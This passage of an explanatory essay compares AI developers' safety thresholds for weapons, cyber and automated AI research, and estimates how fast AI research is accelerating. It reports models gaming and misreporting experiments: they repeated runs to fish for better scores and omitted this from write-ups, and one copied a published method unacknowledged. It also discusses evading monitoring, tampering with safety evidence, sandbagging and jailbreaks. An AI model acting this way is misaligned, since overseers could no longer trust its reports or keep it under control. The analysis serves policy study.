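None of these arguments yet includes a number that a developer or regulator could act on. The closest to a test is Patel's example of an AI video editor that, after six months, knows his preferences and his audience as well as a person would. He offered it as a forecast and didn't say how anyone should respond if it came true. The example also describes one copy in one job, while the danger he describes depends on how many copies learn at once and how much of their learning is kept when the copies are merged. Nobody has proposed a limit for either. Patel also expects progress to be steady, which makes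 a threshold harder to set. He compares continual learning to in-context learning, which was impressive in GPT-3 in 2020 and has improved ever since, with no single moment when it was solved. Sutskever would like to see a cap on the power of the strongest systems, but said he wasn't sure how to do it.

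## The view that weapons and cyber abilities are the warning signs

Most companies that set thresholds start from a particular harm, usually a biological weapon or a cyberattack, and work back to the ability that would make it possible. But the wording of the frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, differs enough that the same model could cross a threshold at one company but not at another.

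### Why developers start from the harm

The risk that a model helps someone use a weapon is easier to reason about than human-like learning, for which there is no agreed test. A developer can trace the steps from a chatbot question to an attack, identify where attackers usually fail, and test whether a model would get them past those points. The developer can also block that kind of help with little inconvenience to other customers, because few of them need to know how to produce a dangerous virus.

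OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a checklist based on similar reasoning. OpenAI tracks an ability, which means testing for it at each major release and preparing safeguards in advance, only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
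3. Severe: thousands of people would die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, and with the tools of about 2021, nobody could cause the harm on that scale, at that cost or with attackers of that kind.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly put it right.

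Three areas meet OpenAI's criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Nuclear and radiological weapons don't, and OpenAI keeps them on a second list of subjects for research. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, a periodic account of the dangers from its models, similarly limits its analysis of weapons to chemical and biological ones. Anthropic reasons that knowledge can speed up work on these much more than work on nuclear weapons, whose would-be makers mostly lack the materials.

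Some critics think this approach overrates misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes for models that stay on the developer's own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first, people would notice, and the developer could withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for pandemics, since withdrawing the model would not stop a pathogen that was already spreading. Anthropic prioritises biological attacks partly because they might come without early warning and because defences are hard to build.

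People do try to misuse the models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven categories that include cyber operations and biological misuse. This is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show how many of these people could have succeeded.

### From a biological threat to a threshold

The February Risk Report contains enough of Anthropic's reasoning to follow one threshold from start to finish. The reasoning starts with individuals or small groups with modest resources who want to kill many people. Such people exist, but attacks with chemical or biological weapons have been rare and have caused few casualties.

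Anthropic argues that a capable enough model could raise novices to the level of experts, well beyond what they could learn from the public internet. To show the scale of the possible harm, the report cites estimates that COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars, so even a modest rise in the chance of a deliberate pandemic would matter a great deal.

Anthropic concentrates on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because it thinks a chemical attack would have to combine many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, giving the authorities chances to notice. The company consulted the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte on this. The resulting capability threshold is that the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

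Anthropic tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold by using substitute tasks, each with a cutoff score. In one, volunteers drafted plans with or without a model, and the cutoff was 2.8 times the score of the group that had only the internet. Volunteers using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as that group, and every plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic gave the model stronger safeguards anyway, because it could no longer rule out that they were needed. It says it is still unsure how skilled real attackers are, how much hands-on laboratory experience matters, and how well the substitute tasks represent the real one.

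The threat model also determines the safeguard. Anthropic expects a novice to need months of work and dozens of exchanges with the model. Its main defence is therefore a set of classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Anthropic worries most about "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past the safeguards on question after question without making the answers worse. It pays outsiders up to $45,000 for finding a new one. If a novice could get a workable plan in one sitting, the classifiers would still help, but Anthropic would be less confident in them.

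A safeguard that fits the threat works only when it is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in filtering, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

### The thresholds compared

The table below compares the thresholds of six developers. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's come from its April 2025 framework. The others come from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025), Meta's first Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025), and the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI (July 2025).

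| Developer and level | What the model can do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve existing safeguards against misuse and theft |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons with the potential to do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Safeguards at least as strong, covering more kinds of use; advice to policymakers |
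| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security during development; misuse safeguards before release |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without people | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
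| OpenAI: cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | Without people, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems"; or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
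| Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind: cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed safety case before release |
| Google DeepMind: harmful manipulation | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | A reviewed safety case before release |
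| Meta: High and Critical, for chemical, biological and cyber threats | High: significantly help with a catastrophic scenario. Critical: uniquely enable one | High: no release. Critical: stop development |
| xAI: weapons and cyber | Answer 1 in 20 or more of a set of restricted questions | No release until the rate is lower |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory: yellow and red lines | Yellow: early signs of a dangerous ability. Red: an intolerable risk | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release. Red: suspend development or release |

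The rows measure different things. A very able model can satisfy xAI's rule by refusing to answer, so the rule tests safeguards more than ability. An assessor using the Shanghai framework considers the model's ability, where it is in use, and who or what might cause the harm. Meta's definition of its Critical level includes the word "uniquely", so a model might not be Critical, however much it helped attackers, if they could get the same help elsewhere.

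The responses differ as well. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at Critical, at least until the company has determined what safeguards would be adequate. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy included a comparable commitment to pause if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place before the next level. The current policy instead separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For novel weapons, it recommends security strong enough to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting such recommendations alone.

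### Who is helped, how much, and compared with what

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower biological thresholds both concern a model helping nearly the same kind of person. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. But OpenAI's threshold requires only that the model help this person create a known threat. Anthropic's also includes deploying the weapon, which must have serious potential for catastrophe. A model that helped a novice make something deadly but hard to spread might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

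OpenAI's upper level for biology, called Critical, has a two-part definition. The first part shifts to experts, who need less help to do more damage, and covers a model that could help them create a new threat. The second part covers a model that could run laboratory equipment and produce a regulated pathogen from start to finish without a person, even if the pathogen has long been known.

The amount of help is the vaguest part. "Meaningful" and "significantly" have no number attached, so the company has to choose one when it designs the tests. Google DeepMind's wording creates a different difficulty, because "additional expected harm" is a probability multiplied by a scale of damage, and someone has to estimate both.

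The comparison matters just as much. Suppose, for illustration, that novices score 60% on a planning task with a new model, 20% with the tools of 2021, and 40% with what is free online today. Then

$$\text{uplift over 2021} = \frac{60}{20} = 3 \qquad \text{uplift over today} = \frac{60}{40} = 1.5$$

The model's score of 2.8 is over the line on the first comparison and well short of it on the second. A moving baseline has the further problem that, if each model is compared with the one before, a long series of small improvements could take novices all the way to a weapon without any single model appearing to help much. OpenAI avoids this by fixing the baseline at 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best models of 2023. But a fixed baseline also counts help that people could already get from someone else's model, so it overstates how much danger a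 particular release adds.

### How a rewording moved Anthropic's line

Anthropic has described its upper biological threshold in at least three ways. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By April 2026, version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the threshold at the ability to "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

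Version 3.3, in May 2026, replaced this with the current wording about scarce expertise. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and "small number" means hundreds.

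In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic called the change a clarification and said that its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would still work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called it "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and another weakening of the policy. He objected that only help that makes up for a shortage of top specialists now counts, as though that shortage were the only obstacle. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* also describes the change as a revision that raises the threshold.

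The critics are right that the wording changed in substance, but the new threshold isn't "strictly harder" to cross, because each version covers cases that the other misses. A model that cut an expert team's work on an exceptionally destructive weapon from five years to two, without replacing any of the experts, would probably cross the old line but not the new one. Anthropic also lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, so a model that could replace the rare specialist, but only for a new weapon about that harmful, would cross the new line and not the old one.

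Still, the first kind of model looks more like the ones Anthropic has built. The Opus 4.8 card places Claude Mythos Preview below the threshold because of its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and deciding which hypotheses to pursue. Those are good reasons to think that a model can't stand in for a leading scientist, but weaker reasons to think that it can't help one, and Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it is uncertain how much a model might speed up people who already have the expertise. In the card for the later Mythos 5, Anthropic again judged the model to be below the threshold, though much less clearly, and thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the language of the old threshold, but whether Mythos 5 would have crossed it depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could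 be, which Anthropic's judgement doesn't specify.

The higher threshold also makes safeguards harder to design. A beginner asking how to make a known weapon is fairly easy to recognise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* points out that experts can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, because much ordinary research involves dangerous things. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier strict enough to stop a weapons programme may also block researchers developing medicines.

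### Disagreement over cyberattacks and manipulation

OpenAI tracks cyber ability for two reasons. Automation could multiply the attacks that criminals and governments already carry out and upset the balance between attack and defence. A model with this ability that can also work by itself for long periods might break through OpenAI's own monitoring, and the company would then lose its means of controlling every other danger. Because of this second risk, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model itself, as well as against its users, before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level.

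The levels are hard to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes High as vague and objects to its emphasis on automation, since models might give human attackers an enormous boost well before they automate anything. It also considers the threshold for Critical extremely high. The first half of the Critical definition requires a model to find serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention, so finding them in one such system with an engineer's guidance would not qualify. Under the second half, a model could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction. OpenAI repeated both halves unchanged in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model.

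Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, though it tests its models' cyber skills and reports the results. This may be partly because the policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. The February Risk Report also contrasts biological weapons with cyberattacks, against which people can build defences. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but he finds it odd to leave them out of the core threats and thinks a company has to deal with them in practice. So a model's cyber skills could matter most in combination with something else, as OpenAI's second reason suggests.

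The companies also disagree about manipulation. Google DeepMind has a threshold for it, and the Shanghai framework covers persuasion and manipulation. Neither Anthropic's thresholds nor OpenAI's two current lists include it, although OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its framework in December 2023. Slow political or commercial persuasion does not fit the five criteria well. Its effects build up gradually, people can sometimes reverse them, and a change of opinion in an experiment is a poor predictor of damage on the scale of thousands of deaths. That may justify leaving it out of a framework for severe harm, but it also means that the criteria are better suited to sudden disasters than gradual ones.

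### Dangers that are not on the list

A list of dangerous abilities can include only dangers that somebody has thought of, and it tends to leave out general abilities that are harmless in themselves. For example, the quick novice imagined earlier could pass every weapons and cyber test in the table on the day of its release.

OpenAI could not easily add learning ability to its list of tracked abilities under its own criteria. The path to harm is plausible, since a system that can learn any job could learn a dangerous one. But no existing test of learning closely tracks the chance of mass casualties, and a fast learner does no damage until it has learned something harmful. Learning would fit better on OpenAI's research list, which includes abilities that aren't direct threats but could undermine safeguards against them. That list has five entries, including long-range autonomy and deliberate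 underperformance in tests, but it does not include learning after release.

The developers first answer that they can revise their lists. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and whenever it learns something significant. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because such tests "may miss emerging risks", and began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. But a company that can add an unforeseen danger to its list can also reword a threshold as its models approach it, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it did so because it understood the danger better or because the old threshold had become inconvenient.

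Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has applied its stronger biological safeguards to every model with similar or greater general capabilities, without repeating the expensive trials with volunteers. A model that became much better at everything would therefore get these safeguards even if nobody had tested it for a particular weapon. This approach covers only the dangers that the existing safeguards address, and it works only if somebody measures the model again after it has improved.

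Anthropic has begun to test a form of learning within biology. In one exercise, Opus 4.8 had to design RNA sequences using a small set of measurements. In a second version, it also received eight reports on earlier attempts, with their scores, and had to improve on them. Anthropic regards this as an early indicator of whether models can learn from previous attempts, as a real design project would require. Both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did better in the second version. However, that version also allowed 24 hours of computer work instead of two, and twice as many tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reports.

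Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is its broadest protection against dangers that nobody has listed. The company expects that a model able to dramatically speed up AI development could bring on "all of the threats listed above (and more)" very quickly.

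## The view that automated AI research is the warning sign

A model that is good only at AI research can't release a pathogen or shut down a power grid, but it could help build a model that can, and then a better one, while the people who test models and design safeguards still worked at human speed. This is the argument for watching automated AI research before anything else. Researchers call the process of AI building better AI recursive self-improvement (RSI). Its fastest form is an "intelligence explosion", a phrase the mathematician I. J. Good used in 1965.

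OpenAI is openly trying to build such a system. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, the company said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but did not yet know how to reach full RSI safely. At about the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

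### How research could feed on itself

AI systems take over part of the work of AI researchers, so the next model arrives sooner. That model is better at research, so it takes over more of the work, and the one after it arrives even sooner. Patel's learners would need jobs throughout the economy to become superintelligent, but this feedback loop could run inside one company's data centres, where outsiders would see little of it.

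Whether the process speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI systems do all the research and that each doubling of their ability also doubles the speed at which they work. The first doubling takes 12 months, and each later one needs $k$ times as much work as the one before. After $n$ doublings, the next one takes

$$T_n = 12 \times \left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^{n} \text{ months}$$

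If $k$ is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then just under 7. The total never passes 48 months, however many doublings there are, which would mean unlimited ability within four years. That can't happen, so the process would reach some physical limit first, but ability might grow a great deal before then. If $k$ is 3, the doublings take 12 months, then 18, then 27, so progress slows down even though humans aren't delaying it. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over the size of $k$, which nobody knows.

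OpenAI fears that new abilities and risks, including risks to human control of the system itself, could appear faster than its current oversight methods could find and deal with them. Anthropic warns that by the time AI does most of the research, it may also do much of the analysis that people rely on to decide whether AI is safe. A deceptive system could then tamper with the evidence about itself, so Anthropic recommends that anyone assessing the risk at that stage consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect.

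### What could hold it back

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical of a sudden take-off, and even people who are alarmed accept that researchers are only one ingredient of progress. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, lists computing power and data as the other ingredients, which AI assistance does not directly increase. Linch argues that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

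In AI the slow part is often the experiment. An idea for a better training method is worth little until somebody has tried it, and a trial may occupy thousands of chips for days. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast still waits just as long for the result. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses a simple formula from economics for this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). It treats research labour and computing power for experiments as equally important:

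$$\text{pace of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

Doubling the labour without adding chips then raises the pace by a factor of only 1.41, which is enough to reverse the result of the earlier illustration. With $k$ at 1.5, each doubling of ability now takes about 6% longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows instead of accelerating. With $k$ at 1.3, it would still accelerate, though less sharply.

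In Cotra's formula, extra labour can partly make up for scarce chips, but this may not hold for some kinds of work. If coding takes half a researcher's time, and the rest, such as deciding what to try and interpreting the results, can't be sped up, then even instant coding would at most double the researcher's output. Thomas Kwa, also at METR, uses such limits to work out what faster coding at Anthropic implies for its research, and notes that colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

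The bottleneck may be less severe than it looks. AI systems can catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing, choose more informative experiments, and find algorithms that let the same chips run more of them. The companies also keep buying more chips. OpenAI nevertheless calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as the other obstacles shrink. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

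### The thresholds in full

Three of the leading developers have thresholds for this ability. Google DeepMind's, like those in the earlier table, come from its September 2025 framework.

| Developer and level | What counts as reaching it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D | Either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at up to five times the cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for problems; systematic alignment tests; risk reports with outside review |
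| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research, which OpenAI would recognise by either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
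| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate | A reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind: automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that is trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable total cost | A reviewed safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

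Most of these levels are hard to check. Google DeepMind attaches no number to "substantially", and OpenAI does not define a superhuman research scientist. Anthropic's wording is the most precise, but it requires a comparison with research done without much help from AI, which no longer happens. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Speedups from more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity do not count.

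Some thresholds also depend on cost. A model that could do the work of Anthropic's whole research staff but cost ten times as much would not meet the replacement test, although it might still meet the test for progress. Google DeepMind's automation level requires the model to be about as cheap as human researchers.

OpenAI's High level is meant as an early milestone. At that level OpenAI requires only better security, so that it has made the larger investments by the time a model becomes Critical. Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold. In March 2025 it split its threshold in two, one for fully automating the work of entry-level researchers and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, though it was finding this harder to rule out. Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month. In the current version it has a single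 threshold, but says it "may be sensible" to add earlier ones that are easier to measure.

Anthropic does not promise to stop development if it crosses the threshold. The main procedural consequence is that at least one outside reviewer must examine a private version of its next risk report if the public version omits important information. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further and include internal controls that would bind everyone at a company, including the chief executive.

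### Faster researchers and faster progress

The doubling in Anthropic's threshold refers to the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, as Anthropic explained in April 2026. The February version described compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean that researchers would become twice as productive.

Its example starts with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of it. Together these give a ninefold increase in what Anthropic calls "effective" scale. Twice the progress means fitting two such years into one:

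$$9 \times 9 = 81, \quad \text{not} \quad 2 \times 9 = 18$$

Unless the supply of chips also speeds up, AI can bring this about only by improving algorithms faster. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to make up the rest of the 81. That is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one, since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Cotra, using a slightly different method, gets a similar speed-up of 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because some of the acceleration may have other causes.

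The speed-up in researchers' work has to be larger still. Under Cotra's square-root formula, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much research labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of help has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks that after some months the speed-up in researchers' work may be about tenfold. She asks readers to imagine every researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside. This would get much more done than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten does not do ten times as much as one person.

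This chain of estimates depends heavily on the formula. For algorithms to improve three times as fast, researchers would need to work about 5 times as fast if labour counted for two thirds of the result and computing power for one third, but 27 times as fast if those weights were reversed. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, but notes that it fits informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their own speed-up at around 12 times. That agreement is weak evidence, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

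METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

The distinction also affects OpenAI's levels. The High level depends on how much help each researcher gets, so OpenAI could reach it while its models improved no faster than before. The one-fifth test for Critical is about the pace of progress, and by the reasoning above, meeting it would require an enormous speed-up of the researchers.

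### Whether OpenAI's limit comes too late

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the one-fifth test would stop development only after most of the damage was done. It takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace of progress jumps to five times normal and stays there. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress would occur before the limit applied.

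The arithmetic is rounded slightly in the critique's favor. Six months at five times the pace would give 30 months of progress, or two and a half years, while seven months would give 35, or nearly three years. Three months, which some people would also call "several", would give only 15. Six of the 30 months of progress would have happened anyway, so the speedup would add two years. In OpenAI's example, a generation of improvement shrinks to four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. In half a year the company would go through six or seven generations of models instead of one.

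The assumption of a sudden jump has the opposite effect. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, that year would bring about three years of progress, and the six months at full speed would raise the total to about five and a half. The critique is therefore right about the timing, and its figure may well be too low. For comparison, a full year at Anthropic's doubled pace would bring one extra year of progress, and Anthropic can also act before a doubling happens if it expects one.

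OpenAI could answer that it need not wait for the slow test, because a superhuman research-scientist agent would also count as Critical and would probably appear earlier. The critique dismisses this sign, arguing that a model already better than the best human researchers leaves no time to prepare. That dismissal seems hasty, because halting at that point would still prevent the months of fivefold progress, provided that OpenAI recognised the agent for what it was. The critique is stronger on this last condition, since OpenAI has published no test for such an agent.

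It also objects to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would still have to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. The critique instead suggests a halt once an independent body judges that models succeed half the time at tasks that take people two months. It concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary.

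### What AI systems can do in research so far

According to OpenAI's September post, its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices by mid-August. For every human working day, the research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents, whereas before June the agents had run for fewer hours than the people worked. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full day to the total.

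The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that its computing power had grown too, so AI doesn't explain the whole increase. The agents mostly wrote code, solved technical problems and monitored training runs, and they did very little high-level planning. They also needed supervision, with a person stepping in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

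Based on such results, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in the amount of code it wrote and the number of experiments it ran.

Two months later OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), which estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the tasks that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model. The median researcher was by then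 using $2,400 of AI a day. These success rates come from real tasks in a working laboratory, so they are more informative than benchmark scores. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and people tend to delegate what they expect to go well.

None of this tests whether AI can come up with a new idea and carry it through. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to find out. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to rediscover Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on this method, and Epoch cut off their access to the internet. Each got 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used for training, and a strong existing method to beat.

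Neither came close to matching the human method's gain. Sol's method produced 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the two methods after similar amounts of time, Sol's share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The models' accounts of their work were misleading. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. If people have to check every result this carefully, they lose much of the time that automation was supposed to save.

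Newer models had an advantage because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, so implementing an idea was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with it. The experiment covers a single method, and other kinds of research may suit the models better. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far higher than models of a year ago would have.

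The newest models also fall short in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. All this is evidence that no model could yet replace Anthropic's entire research staff. It is much weaker evidence about whether progress has doubled, because AI can make researchers far more productive while people still choose the problems and judge the results.

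### How close Anthropic and OpenAI are to their limits

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For eleven weeks, METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, who interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

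METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

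Including models from every developer brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Under the first explanation, Anthropic would be further from its threshold than the headline figure suggests.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. Readers can't check this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks,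 on which much of the argument about an explosion depends. METR did report that it saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Anthropic's estimates had been approaching the threshold for months. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was over two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might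 already have crossed the threshold.

The later system cards are consistent with this. Mowshowitz reports an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and of about 1.7 times in a card for a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku line. METR's figure of 1.9 also covers newer models that Anthropic had used only internally. In early November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

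Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The policy requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, and requires only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause, which METR's guess of 80% would easily satisfy. The doubling is harder to establish. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval that runs from well below two to well above it, so we can't tell from it whether the pace has doubled. The baseline is also uncertain, because if AI was already helping noticeably by 2025, the earlier pace was faster than it would have been without AI, and the comparison understates the change. On the public evidence, Anthropic is close enough to the threshold that an honest assessor could decide either way.

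There is less evidence about OpenAI. An "intern" that handles well-defined tasks sounds more junior than the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High, but every researcher can run several at once, and the definition depends on the total effect. The September post doesn't give a level for self-improvement. There has also been less outside checking. The critique of OpenAI's red line points out that the system card for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement, so the company was the only judge of how close that model had come.

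## The thresholds governments use: computing power, scale of harm and prohibited abilities

Companies write most of the thresholds described so far, test their own models against them and judge the results. A law needs a threshold that outsiders can check, and lawmakers would like it to apply before a model exists, so that regulators have time to prepare. Ability tests can't be used that early, because there is nothing to test until training is well under way.

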